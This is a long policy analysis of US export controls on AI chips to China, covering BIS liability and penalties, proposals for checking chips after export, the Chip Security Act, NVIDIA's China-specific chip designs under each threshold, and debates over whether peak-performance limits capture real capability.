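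Jensen Huang, who was again NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3 that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he also said NVIDIA had complied with the export controls. Both statements can be true, because after a distributor resells a chip, NVIDIA is generally liable for a diversion only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller planned it.

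Under BIS's guidance, an exporter that notices a red flag has to investigate it, so what NVIDIA knew is central. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department told the company.

These cases suggest that declarations about users and destinations are false more often than declarations about chips. But the cases are a skewed sample. Investigators look for smuggling, and before 2026 no rule required an outside laboratory to test a chip before export, so a small understatement of a chip's speed could have gone unnoticed.

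### Liability for false statements

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764* bans false or misleading statements to BIS in connection with an export, as well as hiding important facts. The ban covers statements made through another person, so a Chinese cloud company that gives NVIDIA a false customer list for a license application can break US law without contacting BIS.

Statements also remain in force after the company makes them. If the company learns that an important fact or intention has changed, it must tell BIS in writing immediately. This duty partly fills a gap in the January rule, which sets no procedure for updating the list of remote users. An exporter probably has to report that its buyer has taken on an undisclosed Chinese customer, but only if it learns of the change.

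Companies must keep their export records for five years, and failing to do so is a separate violation. The records of a chip sale would include the application, the contract and the documents behind the certifications. But Avellar and Grunewald note that ordinary exporters don't have to keep inventory logs showing where the chips are. Data centers that BIS has approved as validated end users must keep these logs and report to BIS twice a year.

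The penalties depend on whether the violation was deliberate:

- **Civil:** The 2018 export control law allows a fine of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.
- **Criminal:** A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

The civil maximum can be much larger. For 10,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, it would be $600 million. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which might hurt a chipmaker more than either fine. If a company got its license through a false statement, the license is void from the day BIS issued it, so the shipments it covered were unlicensed.

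An investigation can end with no action, a warning letter, a civil case or a referral to the Justice Department, according to CustomsMobile. BIS opens a civil case by sending a charging letter that describes the alleged violation and the possible penalties.

Companies can reduce their penalties by reporting their own violations, provided BIS receives the report before the government has learned of the problem from another source and started an inquiry. For a serious violation, the company first sends a short notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account. It can combine minor violations, such as small errors in customs filings, into one report each quarter. BIS treats a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as a reason for a harsher penalty. Reporting doesn't prevent a criminal case, so a company that reports a willful violation by its own staff risks prosecution.

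### How much BIS can check

BIS promised in its January 2026 rule to "routinely confirm" exporters' certifications, but it didn't specify how often or which parts it would check. Some checks, such as comparing a declared TPP with a data sheet, take minutes. Confirming that a cloud company in Shenzhen keeps military users off its servers could take weeks and would need cooperation in China.

Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS's small budget and outdated technology make it hard to carry out its existing checks. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, more than twice the roughly $191 million it had in 2025, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even that to be enough. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also describes BIS as short of resources. It recommends more investigators and overseas attachés, and closer work with customs officials in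 places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates.

BIS can make up for some of this by sampling. Suppose a data center has secretly sent 10% of its licensed chips elsewhere. If an inspector picked 44 serial numbers at random from the license records and asked to see those chips, at least one would be missing about 99% of the time, whether the site should have 1,000 chips or 100,000. The inspector would still have to get to the site and recognize a fake.

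### Proposals for checking chips after export

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that they think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could start within about a year. They rate how hard each would be to evade.

| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trace chips through shipping documents | Low | Forged papers and many small resellers |
| Visit the data center | High | Cost and staged equipment |
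| Inspect by fixed video camera | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Direct staff through a live video tour | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Ask for randomly chosen chips back | High | Needs a registry and trained staff abroad |
| Measure how quickly chips answer a server | High | Works only when chips are online |
| Investigate high-risk customers more deeply | Medium | Incomplete ownership records |
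| Audit those investigations | Medium | Exporters may leave customers out |
| Compare a customer's stated use with its business | Low | Convincing front companies |
| Audit how much computing each cloud customer gets | Medium | Customers can use several providers |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they didn't test the methods. The high rating for site visits may look generous after the Super Micro indictment. To address this, the researchers say inspectors should also switch equipment on, look for tampered labels and check the identity of everyone present. All three methods with a high rating check location. Methods for checking users and uses are rated lower, although the November 2026 rule depends more on who uses a chip than on where it is.

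Recalling chips is the simplest of the three. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A chip in China would be hard to get back in time. Taking chips out of servers is routine. In a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at one supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of failures. BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip, and someone at the embassy would need to know how to recognize a replica.

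Reply times can put an upper limit on how far away a chip is. A trusted server sends a message that only a particular chip can answer, using a secret key stored in the chip, and times the reply. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. Over fiber, a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers away. Faster links could shorten that, but only to about 17 milliseconds, the round-trip time at the speed of light in a vacuum.

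An owner who adds delay only makes a chip look farther away. Making it look closer is harder, but someone could do it by taking over a trusted server or using an unusually fast connection to exploit a generous time limit. BIS would therefore need many servers near places with a high risk of smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. CSIS gives the same range for 100 to 500 servers, or $25,000 per server per year. NVIDIA is developing its own version.

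CSIS notes that many secure data centers keep their chips off the internet, and that large cloud companies don't run all their chips at once. A chip that doesn't report its location might be in China, in a warehouse or behind a firewall. BIS could use missing reports to decide where to send inspectors, but not as proof of smuggling. CSIS also warns that foreign buyers may distrust chips that report their location. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and NVIDIA denied building any.

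BIS also can't learn much about how a chip is used from its location. A chip in Singapore can serve an American university in the morning and a Chinese military contractor in the afternoon. To check how it is used, someone has to look at the operator's records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the total number of operations each cloud customer's chips perform, calculated from the number of chips, their peak speed, how busy they are and how long they run.

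The limit BIS adopted two months later applies to capacity at any one time, so an audit designed that way wouldn't match it. The operator would exceed the limit by renting 800 H200s to Chinese customers for a single day, but not by renting them 700 for a year, although the 700 chips could do about 320 times as much work. Auditors would also need to record how many chips each customer could use at once.

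Software can help identify what customers use the chips for. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Researchers haven't systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work. The November rule requires telling a recommender system from a chatbot, which is a different task from recognizing training.

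BIS could accredit private auditors to do some of the checking, though no such system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid the auditors, the audits would have the same conflict of interest as the laboratory tests.

### The Chip Security Act

In December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some checks after export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March. On December 8, leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the bill includes the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The three acts would limit exports of chips and the machines that make them.

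According to Bloomberg, Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on December 9, before final votes in both chambers. As of that date, none of the three chip export measures was law.

The March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted the chip. The department could choose a location signal or periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner could prepare for a visit. Rehman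 claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment illustrate this risk.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, had said privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

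Under the March wording, a chip already running in Malaysia when the requirement takes effect would apparently not need a security mechanism until someone moved it again.

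## How chips have been designed to stay under the limits

BIS publishes most of its limits, so chipmakers can read them before deciding what to sell. NVIDIA has repeatedly responded to a new limit by making a chip for Chinese customers that falls just below it. Each time, it reduced the specification that BIS had limited and left other useful features largely unchanged.

| Limits | NVIDIA's response | What NVIDIA cut | What it left |
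|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: TPP of 4,800 combined with links of 600 GB/s | A800, H800 | Links between chips | Arithmetic and memory |
| October 2023: TPP and performance density | H20 | Arithmetic | Memory and links |
| April 2025: memory and interconnect bandwidth | RTX 6000D | Memory speed | Arithmetic, within the 2023 limits |

### Slower links on the A800 and H800

In late August 2022, the Commerce Department sent NVIDIA a letter ordering it to stop selling the A100, then its most important chip, to Chinese customers. The letter put about $400 million in sales at risk, according to The Wire China (2023), and NVIDIA's share price fell 6%.

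The October 2022 rule replaced this ban on one company's product with general limits. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, so BIS set both limits at about the A100's level.

The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA could avoid it by reducing either figure, and it chose to reduce the link speed. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives 400 GB/s for the A800 and 300 GB/s for the H800, although other accounts give 400 GB/s for the H800 too. Both H800 figures are less than half of the H100's 900 GB/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the processors as basically identical to the originals, except that NVIDIA also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter little for AI.

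The H800 had a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit, but it was outside 3A090 because its links were slow enough. A chip with an even higher TPP would also have been outside 3A090 if its links were slow enough, no matter how high the TPP was.

Slow links matter most when many chips train a model together. Suppose each chip does 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and then sends 10 gigabytes to its neighbors. An H100 can send 450 GB/s in one direction, so the transfer takes about 22 milliseconds. An H800 can send 200 GB/s, so the transfer takes 50 milliseconds. The whole step takes 150 milliseconds on the H800, about 23% longer than the 122 milliseconds on the H100. But if the software can send the data while the arithmetic is still running, the step takes about 100 milliseconds on either chip.

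The Chinese company DeepSeek put a lot of work into this kind of software. According to ICLE, a US research center for law and economics, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or about 15%, to handle communication between chips. Some of these would be needed even without the export rule, since chips with fast links also have to exchange data.

IFP says H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the chips DeepSeek used for its V3 and R1 models, and that H800s were on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked them. IFP still thinks the controls slowed Chinese companies. DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem was always the bans on advanced chips, never money.

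BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. According to CSIS, BIS had overestimated how much slow links would limit buyers. Manufacturers could also easily evade the test by understating a chip's link speed or selling it with a "configurable" speed that the buyer could raise later.

### Less arithmetic and fast memory on the H20

The October 2023 rule, which set combined limits on TPP and performance density, seemed to leave very little room for designing compliant chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected that no hardware within the limits could efficiently run large transformers, the type of model behind chatbots.

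Within weeks, there were reports of three new NVIDIA chips for China. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists them as the H20, L20 and L2. Each is just under a different limit.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Nearest limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
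| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

The L2's performance density is high enough that 3A090 would cover the chip if its TPP were 1,600. The L20's TPP is above 1,600, but its larger die keeps its performance density down. The H20 has the largest die and the highest TPP of the three.

NVIDIA made the H20 from the same processor design as the H100 and H200, with many of the arithmetic units turned off. Chipmakers already disable part of nearly every large chip, which makes this easier. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full design has 18,432 general-purpose cores, but that NVIDIA's products based on it have 16,896 or 14,592. The spare cores let NVIDIA switch off the defective parts of a die and still sell it. Some dies too flawed for an H100 may have been good enough for an H20.

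The density limit also meant that NVIDIA couldn't save silicon by making the H20 smaller, so the chip had to be almost as large as a more powerful one. At a TPP of 2,368, a die under 740 square millimeters would have had a density above 3.2 and fallen under 3A090.b. A die under 400 square millimeters would have fallen under 3A090.a, which also covers the H100.

Chip designers normally do the opposite. Ning's doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), explains that engineers have traditionally sought the most performance from the smallest area, because area largely determines manufacturing cost. It calls the current regulations counterintuitive from that point of view. BIS could reply that the extra cost of a larger chip is useful.

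NVIDIA made the H20 by cutting most of the H100's arithmetic performance. The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth or the speed of links between chips, so the H20 had about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, which NVIDIA had reduced on the H800.

The H20's usefulness depended on the buyer's workload. Matching the peak arithmetic performance of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,700 H20s. For inference, IFP found that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100, so about 830 H20s would match 1,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis was therefore roughly right about training but wrong about text generation.

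By April 2025, IFP estimated that China had about a million H20s, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion. That is about $12,300 each, so matching one H100's arithmetic performance would take $82,000 worth of H20s. The H20 was therefore poor value for training, but the size of the order shows that Chinese demand for it was still strong.

### The April 2025 letter

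IFP argued that BIS could stop the order without a new rule. The EAR already required a license for many less powerful chips, including the H20, if the seller knew they would go into a "supercomputer" in China. IFP calculated that a data center with about 2,700 H20s would qualify as one. To stay below that threshold, the three buyers would have had to spread their chips across around 500 data centers. IFP also cited Tencent reports suggesting that the company had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s.

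Shortly after IFP published this, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government now required a license for the H20 because of the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or the two combined.

The government gave NVIDIA this instruction directly instead of publishing a rule. But the thresholds soon became known, because Intel reportedly told its Chinese customers about them. A chip needed a license if it reached any of these figures:

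- **Total DRAM bandwidth:** 1,400 GB/s
- **Interconnect bandwidth:** 1,100 GB/s
- **Both combined:** 1,700 GB/s

The GAIN AI Act later used the same three limits. The H20 was far over the first. Its links, at 1,028 GB/s including PCI Express, were just under the second. Its combined total of about 5,000 GB/s was far over the third.

The new limits ruled out the combination of fast memory and fast links that made the H20 attractive. A chip with full-speed NVLink would have had less than 700 GB/s left for memory, and a chip at the memory limit could have had only about 300 GB/s of link bandwidth.

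NVIDIA designed another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, which uses ordinary graphics memory. Reuters reported in September 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB/s, 2 GB/s below the limit. This time NVIDIA had to give up much more of what its customers wanted. With 8-bit weights, a simple upper bound on the speed of Llama 2 70B is about 57 tokens per second on an H20 but only about 20 at the RTX 6000D's memory bandwidth. Reuters found little demand for the card among large Chinese companies.

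The restriction on the H20 didn't last. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use, but by July 2025 the government had told the company it would grant licenses. Then China blocked imports. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If so, it succeeded in December, when President Trump approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

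In the meantime, Trump had declined to allow sales of another chip for China, the B30A. With about half the performance of a B300, it was far above the published limits, so NVIDIA needed a political decision to sell it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same total performance and memory bandwidth. This supports BIS's reason for limiting performance density.

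According to Tom's Hardware, the January 2026 rule specifically restricts chips that leading suppliers design only for China. The rule's 50% cap excludes these chips because they have no US sales. But the cap applies only to case-by-case license review, so a company can still design a chip that doesn't need a license.

### What simulations say about compliant chips

NVIDIA based its China chips on existing processors, but a company designing from scratch could do better. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) simulated how quickly many compliant designs would run large language models. They describe their paper, *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, as the first study of how these limits affect chip architecture.

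Compared with a restricted chip, the best compliant designs were 4% faster at reading prompts and 27% faster at generating text. This is expected when rules limit arithmetic but not memory bandwidth. The study covers inference, so it doesn't show that a compliant chip would also match a restricted one in training.

*SPAD* (2025), a simulation study of specialized inference chips, suggests that a chip can lose some computing capacity with little effect on the speed of text generation. Its "decode chip" has less computing capacity and smaller caches than a simulated H100, and its die is 36% smaller and its power rating 28% lower. On average, it still generates text at 97% of the H100's speed. It falls behind only with batches of about 256 or more, where computing capacity starts to affect speed.

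The same study describes a "prefill chip" for reading prompts. It has about twice the H100's matrix performance on a die of similar size, but less memory bandwidth. A limit on TPP would easily catch this chip, but a limit on memory bandwidth might miss it. The decode chip has the opposite profile. An operator could use the two together, so BIS would need both kinds of limit to cover them.

Ning and Wentzlaff propose an "architecture-first" approach, in which regulators would limit a chip's internal design as well as its performance. They argue that TPP alone is a poor predictor because chips with the same score can perform very differently. Adding architectural constraints narrowed the spread of results by up to 42.4 times. For example, if chips under a TPP limit took 10 to 52 milliseconds to produce a token, narrowing that 42-millisecond spread by 42.4 times would reduce it to about one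 millisecond.

That would give BIS a much better idea of what it was allowing a company to sell. But 42.4 is the best case in a simulation of current language models, and a constraint chosen for those models might predict less if developers changed how their models work.

Ning and Wentzlaff also suggest replacing the test of whether a company designs or markets a chip for data centers with one based on architectural features. Regulators could define gaming chips as those whose design makes them poor at AI, and an official could then examine the chip instead of the advertising. Chipmakers would probably object that such a definition could make gaming cards worse at running games, because many games now use AI to sharpen images and raise frame rates.

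### How large a gap the limits created

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 NVIDIA data center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 to measure how much the controls hold back foreign buyers. Dense 16-bit speed grew by about 62% a year, and 32-bit speed by about 51%. 64-bit speed grew more slowly, doubling every 2.05 to 3.79 years, while release prices doubled about every five years.

These rates are higher than some other estimates, such as the 36% a year that the research group Epoch AI found at 16 bits. Epoch AI studied 170 devices from several makers and analyzed NVIDIA's matrix units separately from its general-purpose cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because both compete for space on the chip. Their approach is better suited to export controls, since most buyers want NVIDIA's data center chips and TPP counts a chip's fastest mode, whichever units provide it.

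The gap was estimated by dividing the total processing performance (TPP) of the B300, the best chip available in the United States, by that of the best chip NVIDIA could export.

| Rules | Best chip for export | Gap in TPP |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | 3.54 times |
| 2025, before the H200 decision | H20 | 23.6 times |
| After the H200 decision | H200 | 3.54 times |

(These ratios imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, a little below the 60,000 of its fastest version.)

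The first and last figures are the same because the H800 and H200 use the same processor design and have the same TPP. On this measure, the United States has gone back to what it allowed in 2022, although the H200 has full-speed links and faster memory.

If performance doubles every 1.43 years, a 23.6-fold gap is about six and a half years of progress, and a 3.54-fold gap is about two and a half. This conversion is rough because the B300's TPP comes from its 4-bit mode, while the growth rate is for 16-bit numbers. The researchers make a similar comparison, saying that the 2025 limits held exports to a level that NVIDIA had passed in 2020.

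The gap looks much smaller on other measures. The B300 delivered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, and it delivers 2.57 times as much as the H200. Its memory bandwidth, about 8,000 GB/s, is only twice the H20's. A company that mainly wanted to run chatbots was therefore much less than six years behind.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also assume that the controls work and that nobody else sells comparable chips. McGuire estimates that the best US chips have about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, so a Chinese buyer who could get Huawei's chips faced a smaller gap than 23.6 times. But few of Huawei's chips are available. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimates, it would produce only about 5% of NVIDIA's total computing power.

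### Did smuggling replace lawful workarounds?

Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *Part III* of a series on building safeguards into AI chips that technical thresholds are always imperfect but can still work. They say that BIS's October 2023 update appears to have covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced lawful workarounds.

Between the update and the H200 decision, NVIDIA had no lawful way to sell China a training chip with arithmetic performance close to the H100's. Chinese buyers who wanted one had to smuggle it or rent it abroad. CSIS cites investigations that found bulk orders of smuggled chips worth more than $100 million, including whole servers.

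The argument is less convincing for inference. Chinese companies lawfully bought about a million H20s after the update, and the US government apparently considered the chips relevant enough to restrict them in the same month that Aarne and Petrie published their report. The growth in smuggling also doesn't prove that smuggled chips replaced lawful ones. Demand for AI chips rose sharply after 2023 and would probably have increased smuggling even if the rules hadn't changed.

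Aarne and Petrie expect regulators to keep revising BIS's thresholds as technology changes. Regulators' record of doing this is mixed. NVIDIA announced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule, and BIS took another eleven months to control it. Reports of the H20 appeared about a month after the October 2023 rule, and the government didn't restrict it until April 2025.

### Compliance or evasion

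Designing a chip to fall below a published limit complies with the rules, as long as the declared figures are true. Export control entry 3A090 covers chips with certain capabilities, so it doesn't cover a chip without them, whatever the maker's motives. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead made this point about the H20, L20 and L2, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS calls the A800 and H800 "legal circumvention" and treats smuggling as a separate problem.

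In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her warning still implied that the chip would be legal until BIS changed the rule.

It also put chipmakers in an awkward position, because a published limit defines what they can sell, and Raimondo was telling them not to aim for it. A company could leave a wider margin, but nobody had said how wide. If NVIDIA had given the H20 a TPP of 1,900 instead of 2,368, the chip would have lost a fifth of its processing performance but none of the memory bandwidth that later got it restricted.

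A chip that stays under the limits can still be sold illegally. The H20 was outside 3A090, but selling it to a customer known to be building a supercomputer in China could break the separate rule on end uses. IFP argued that an order for 1.3 million chips was itself a red flag that NVIDIA had a duty to investigate.

The clearest case of evasion would be a chip that the buyer could speed up past its stated performance. If a company sold an H800 whose links the buyer could restore to 900 GB/s with a software change, the data sheet figure would be misleading, and the company could be liable for a false statement. Chipmakers can turn off parts of a chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses on the die, or limit its speed in software, which a skilled buyer may be able to undo. BIS can't tell from a TPP or bandwidth figure alone which method a company used.

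## Does disclosure steer regulation toward what can be measured?

A form can record a chip's TPP, but not what a laboratory in Beijing could do with ten thousand of those chips. The worry about numerical limits is that once the law depends on declared figures, officials will focus on those figures and little else. Chipmakers design to them, laboratories test them, and when a limit fails, BIS looks for a better number, as it did when it moved from link speed to performance density and later to memory bandwidth. A company could then follow every rule without anyone working out what the chips make possible or who ends up using them.

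No single author seems to have made the whole argument that disclosure steers regulation toward what can be measured. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) come closest in *Whack-a-Chip*. They call performance thresholds "deeply flawed" and "blind to the intended downstream use" of the models people train on the chips, but they don't criticize what exporters declare. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas warns of "legibility theater", in which analysts judging whether the controls work measure what is easy to count instead of what matters. Harithas does not apply the term to BIS or exporters.

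It is partly true that governments chose chips because they can count them. Ansari lists three reasons for regulating computing power instead of data or algorithms: authorities can detect it, keep people from getting it, and quantify it. Only the last is about measurement, but a limit is hard to write without a way to quantify what it covers.

### Peak speed and the work chips deliver

TPP is a theoretical maximum, and real training runs fall far short of it. Developers measure the shortfall with "model FLOP utilization", which is the arithmetic a model's training needs divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports an average of about 20% over two weeks on a group of the company's large internal clusters, and gives 35% to 50% as the healthy range.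 Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on B300s, or 18% averaged over all the steps the company ran. xAI was getting about 11% from roughly 500,000 NVIDIA chips, according to a person who described an internal memo to The Information. At 40%, it could have done the same work with about 137,500 chips.

Some of the loss comes from chips waiting for data or for one another. Some comes from the clock. The advertised peak assumes that the chip runs at its maximum clock speed, but chips slow down to stay within their power and temperature limits. Pedersen and colleagues combine the two effects:

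share of peak ≈ share of cycles in which the matrix units are busy × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the matrix units are busy half the time and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the chip delivers about 40% of its peak.

The same chips, with the same TPP, can deliver very different shares of their peak performance depending on the job. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports training five language models on the same four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million weights, used 12.4% of the chips' peak. Models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion weights used about 51%, and one with 6 billion used 41.8%.

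TPP is a poor forecast of how much work a buyer will get done, but that doesn't mean BIS should ask for delivered performance instead. A seller can't know that figure before the sale, because it depends on the buyer's software and skill, and the buyer can improve it later without changing the hardware. Even operators can get it wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job on 288 chips that reported 54% utilization when the chips' counters showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. A limit on peak speed covers the best a determined buyer could do, which is a sensible assumption for a security rule.

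Peak figures mislead when two chips fall short of them by different amounts. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H200's processing power about 32% above that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, but adds that the real gap is wider because Huawei's software malfunctions more, especially in large clusters. Peak figures can also understate a chip's usefulness, as with the H20. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that the H20's reduced arithmetic capacity hardly matters for work that needs fewer than 74 operations per byte read from memory, which includes generating text at realistic batch sizes.

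### What a limit on one chip does to a cluster

Buyers of AI chips usually want a total amount of computing power, which they can reach by buying more of a slower chip. The extra cost then matters most, and IFP's comparison of the B300 and H200 suggests that it is modest.

A B300 is 3.8 times as powerful as an H200 when measured by TPP, but about 2.5 times as fast when both chips use 8-bit numbers. IFP preferred the 8-bit comparison in December 2025 because it knew of no leading company that had yet used the B300's extra 4-bit speed to train a large model. The H200 delivers about 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

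IFP then estimates the cost of building an H200 cluster with the same 8-bit speed as a B300 cluster. The H200 cluster would need 2.25 times as many eight-chip servers. The table compares the two clusters' costs using IFP's figures for servers, networking and energy, with the B300 cluster's total set at 100.

| Cost | B300 cluster | Multiplied by | H200 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 1.23 | 87 |
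| Networking | 19 | 2.25 | 43 |
| Energy | 10 | 1.52 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | | 145 |

IFP estimates that a Chinese company barred from buying B300s but allowed to buy H200s could match an American training cluster for about 50% more money. The extra cost is partly because a bigger cluster can need more layers of network switches. IFP expects the Chinese government to pay part of the difference. If developers learn to train entirely in 4-bit numbers, the H200 cluster would cost about five times as much.

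Inference shows how far a per-chip figure can stray. NVIDIA has advertised its GB200, which uses Blackwell chips, as 30 times as fast as the H200. IFP divides that by 2 because the comparison used different number formats, by 3.5 because it assumed poor networking for the H200, and by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper. That leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. (For large models that have to respond quickly, with H200s linked only in groups of eight, IFP's experts put it at 2.5 to 5 times.)

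BIS has partly answered this objection. Performance density, the 50% cap on H200 exports and the 12,000,000 limit on data centers all take quantity into account. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) argues that the H200 cap is still too loose, because it could allow up to 2 million sales. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times China's total computing power, and they would set exports to keep the ratio at around 8 or 9.

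No exporter could certify that ratio. To calculate it, the government would need to know how many chips China owns, makes and smuggles, and how long they last. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. Harithas doubts that national totals are the right measure, since China might only need to gather enough chips for one laboratory. Moving from the chip to the cluster to the country gets closer to measuring what worries officials, but each step makes it harder for a company to find the figure on a data sheet.

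### "Whack-a-Chip" and better software

Gupta and colleagues published *Whack-a-Chip* in late 2024, when the H20 was still sold openly in China. They argued that efficient software had eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model from the Chinese company Tencent.

The analysis relied on reading Tencent's released code for clues about the hardware, without training anything. The code used a communication library that works only with NVIDIA chips, a 16-bit number format that NVIDIA has supported since the A100's generation, and a direct way of moving data between chips that NVIDIA reserves for its data center products. These features narrowed the candidates to a few recent data center chips, but couldn't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100. The evidence for the H20 is a statement by Tencent in the project's description.

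The paper also lists the techniques that made the model cheaper to train. One is a "mixture of experts", in which the model uses only some of its weights for each token. Another is software that splits the model across many chips with little wasted time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that companies can use such methods to sidestep TPP.

A company with enough H20s and time could train Hunyuan-Large without any breakthrough in software, which makes Tencent's achievement look less surprising. The model uses 52 billion weights per token, so each trillion tokens of training text takes about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H20s would need about six days per trillion tokens, and 10,000 H100s about 22 hours. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which made its remaining disadvantage look small, but by TPP the H20 has about 15% of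 the H100's performance.

The paper's example of NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming cards is harder to answer. NVIDIA had used its driver software to stop the cards from exchanging data directly, but in June 2024 a start-up, Tiny Corp., released its own driver that removed the block. The cards' TPP didn't change, but they became more useful in clusters. A figure that a company certifies at the time of sale can't reflect how programmers will later modify the product.

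Later evidence of software gains is stronger than the Tencent case. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if they are right, DeepSeek used about an eleventh as much peak computing capacity as Meta, because the two chips have the same TPP. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that better algorithms, along with weak enforcement and a growing grey market, have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

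Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help whoever has more chips. If a new method cuts the computing power needed for training to a tenth, a company with 100,000 chips still has ten times the computing power of one with 10,000. For example, Reflection AI says its Beam model needs a quarter to a third of the computing power of many comparable models to run, yet the company used about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300s for four weeks in one stage of training and found that the model was still improving as it added more computing power.

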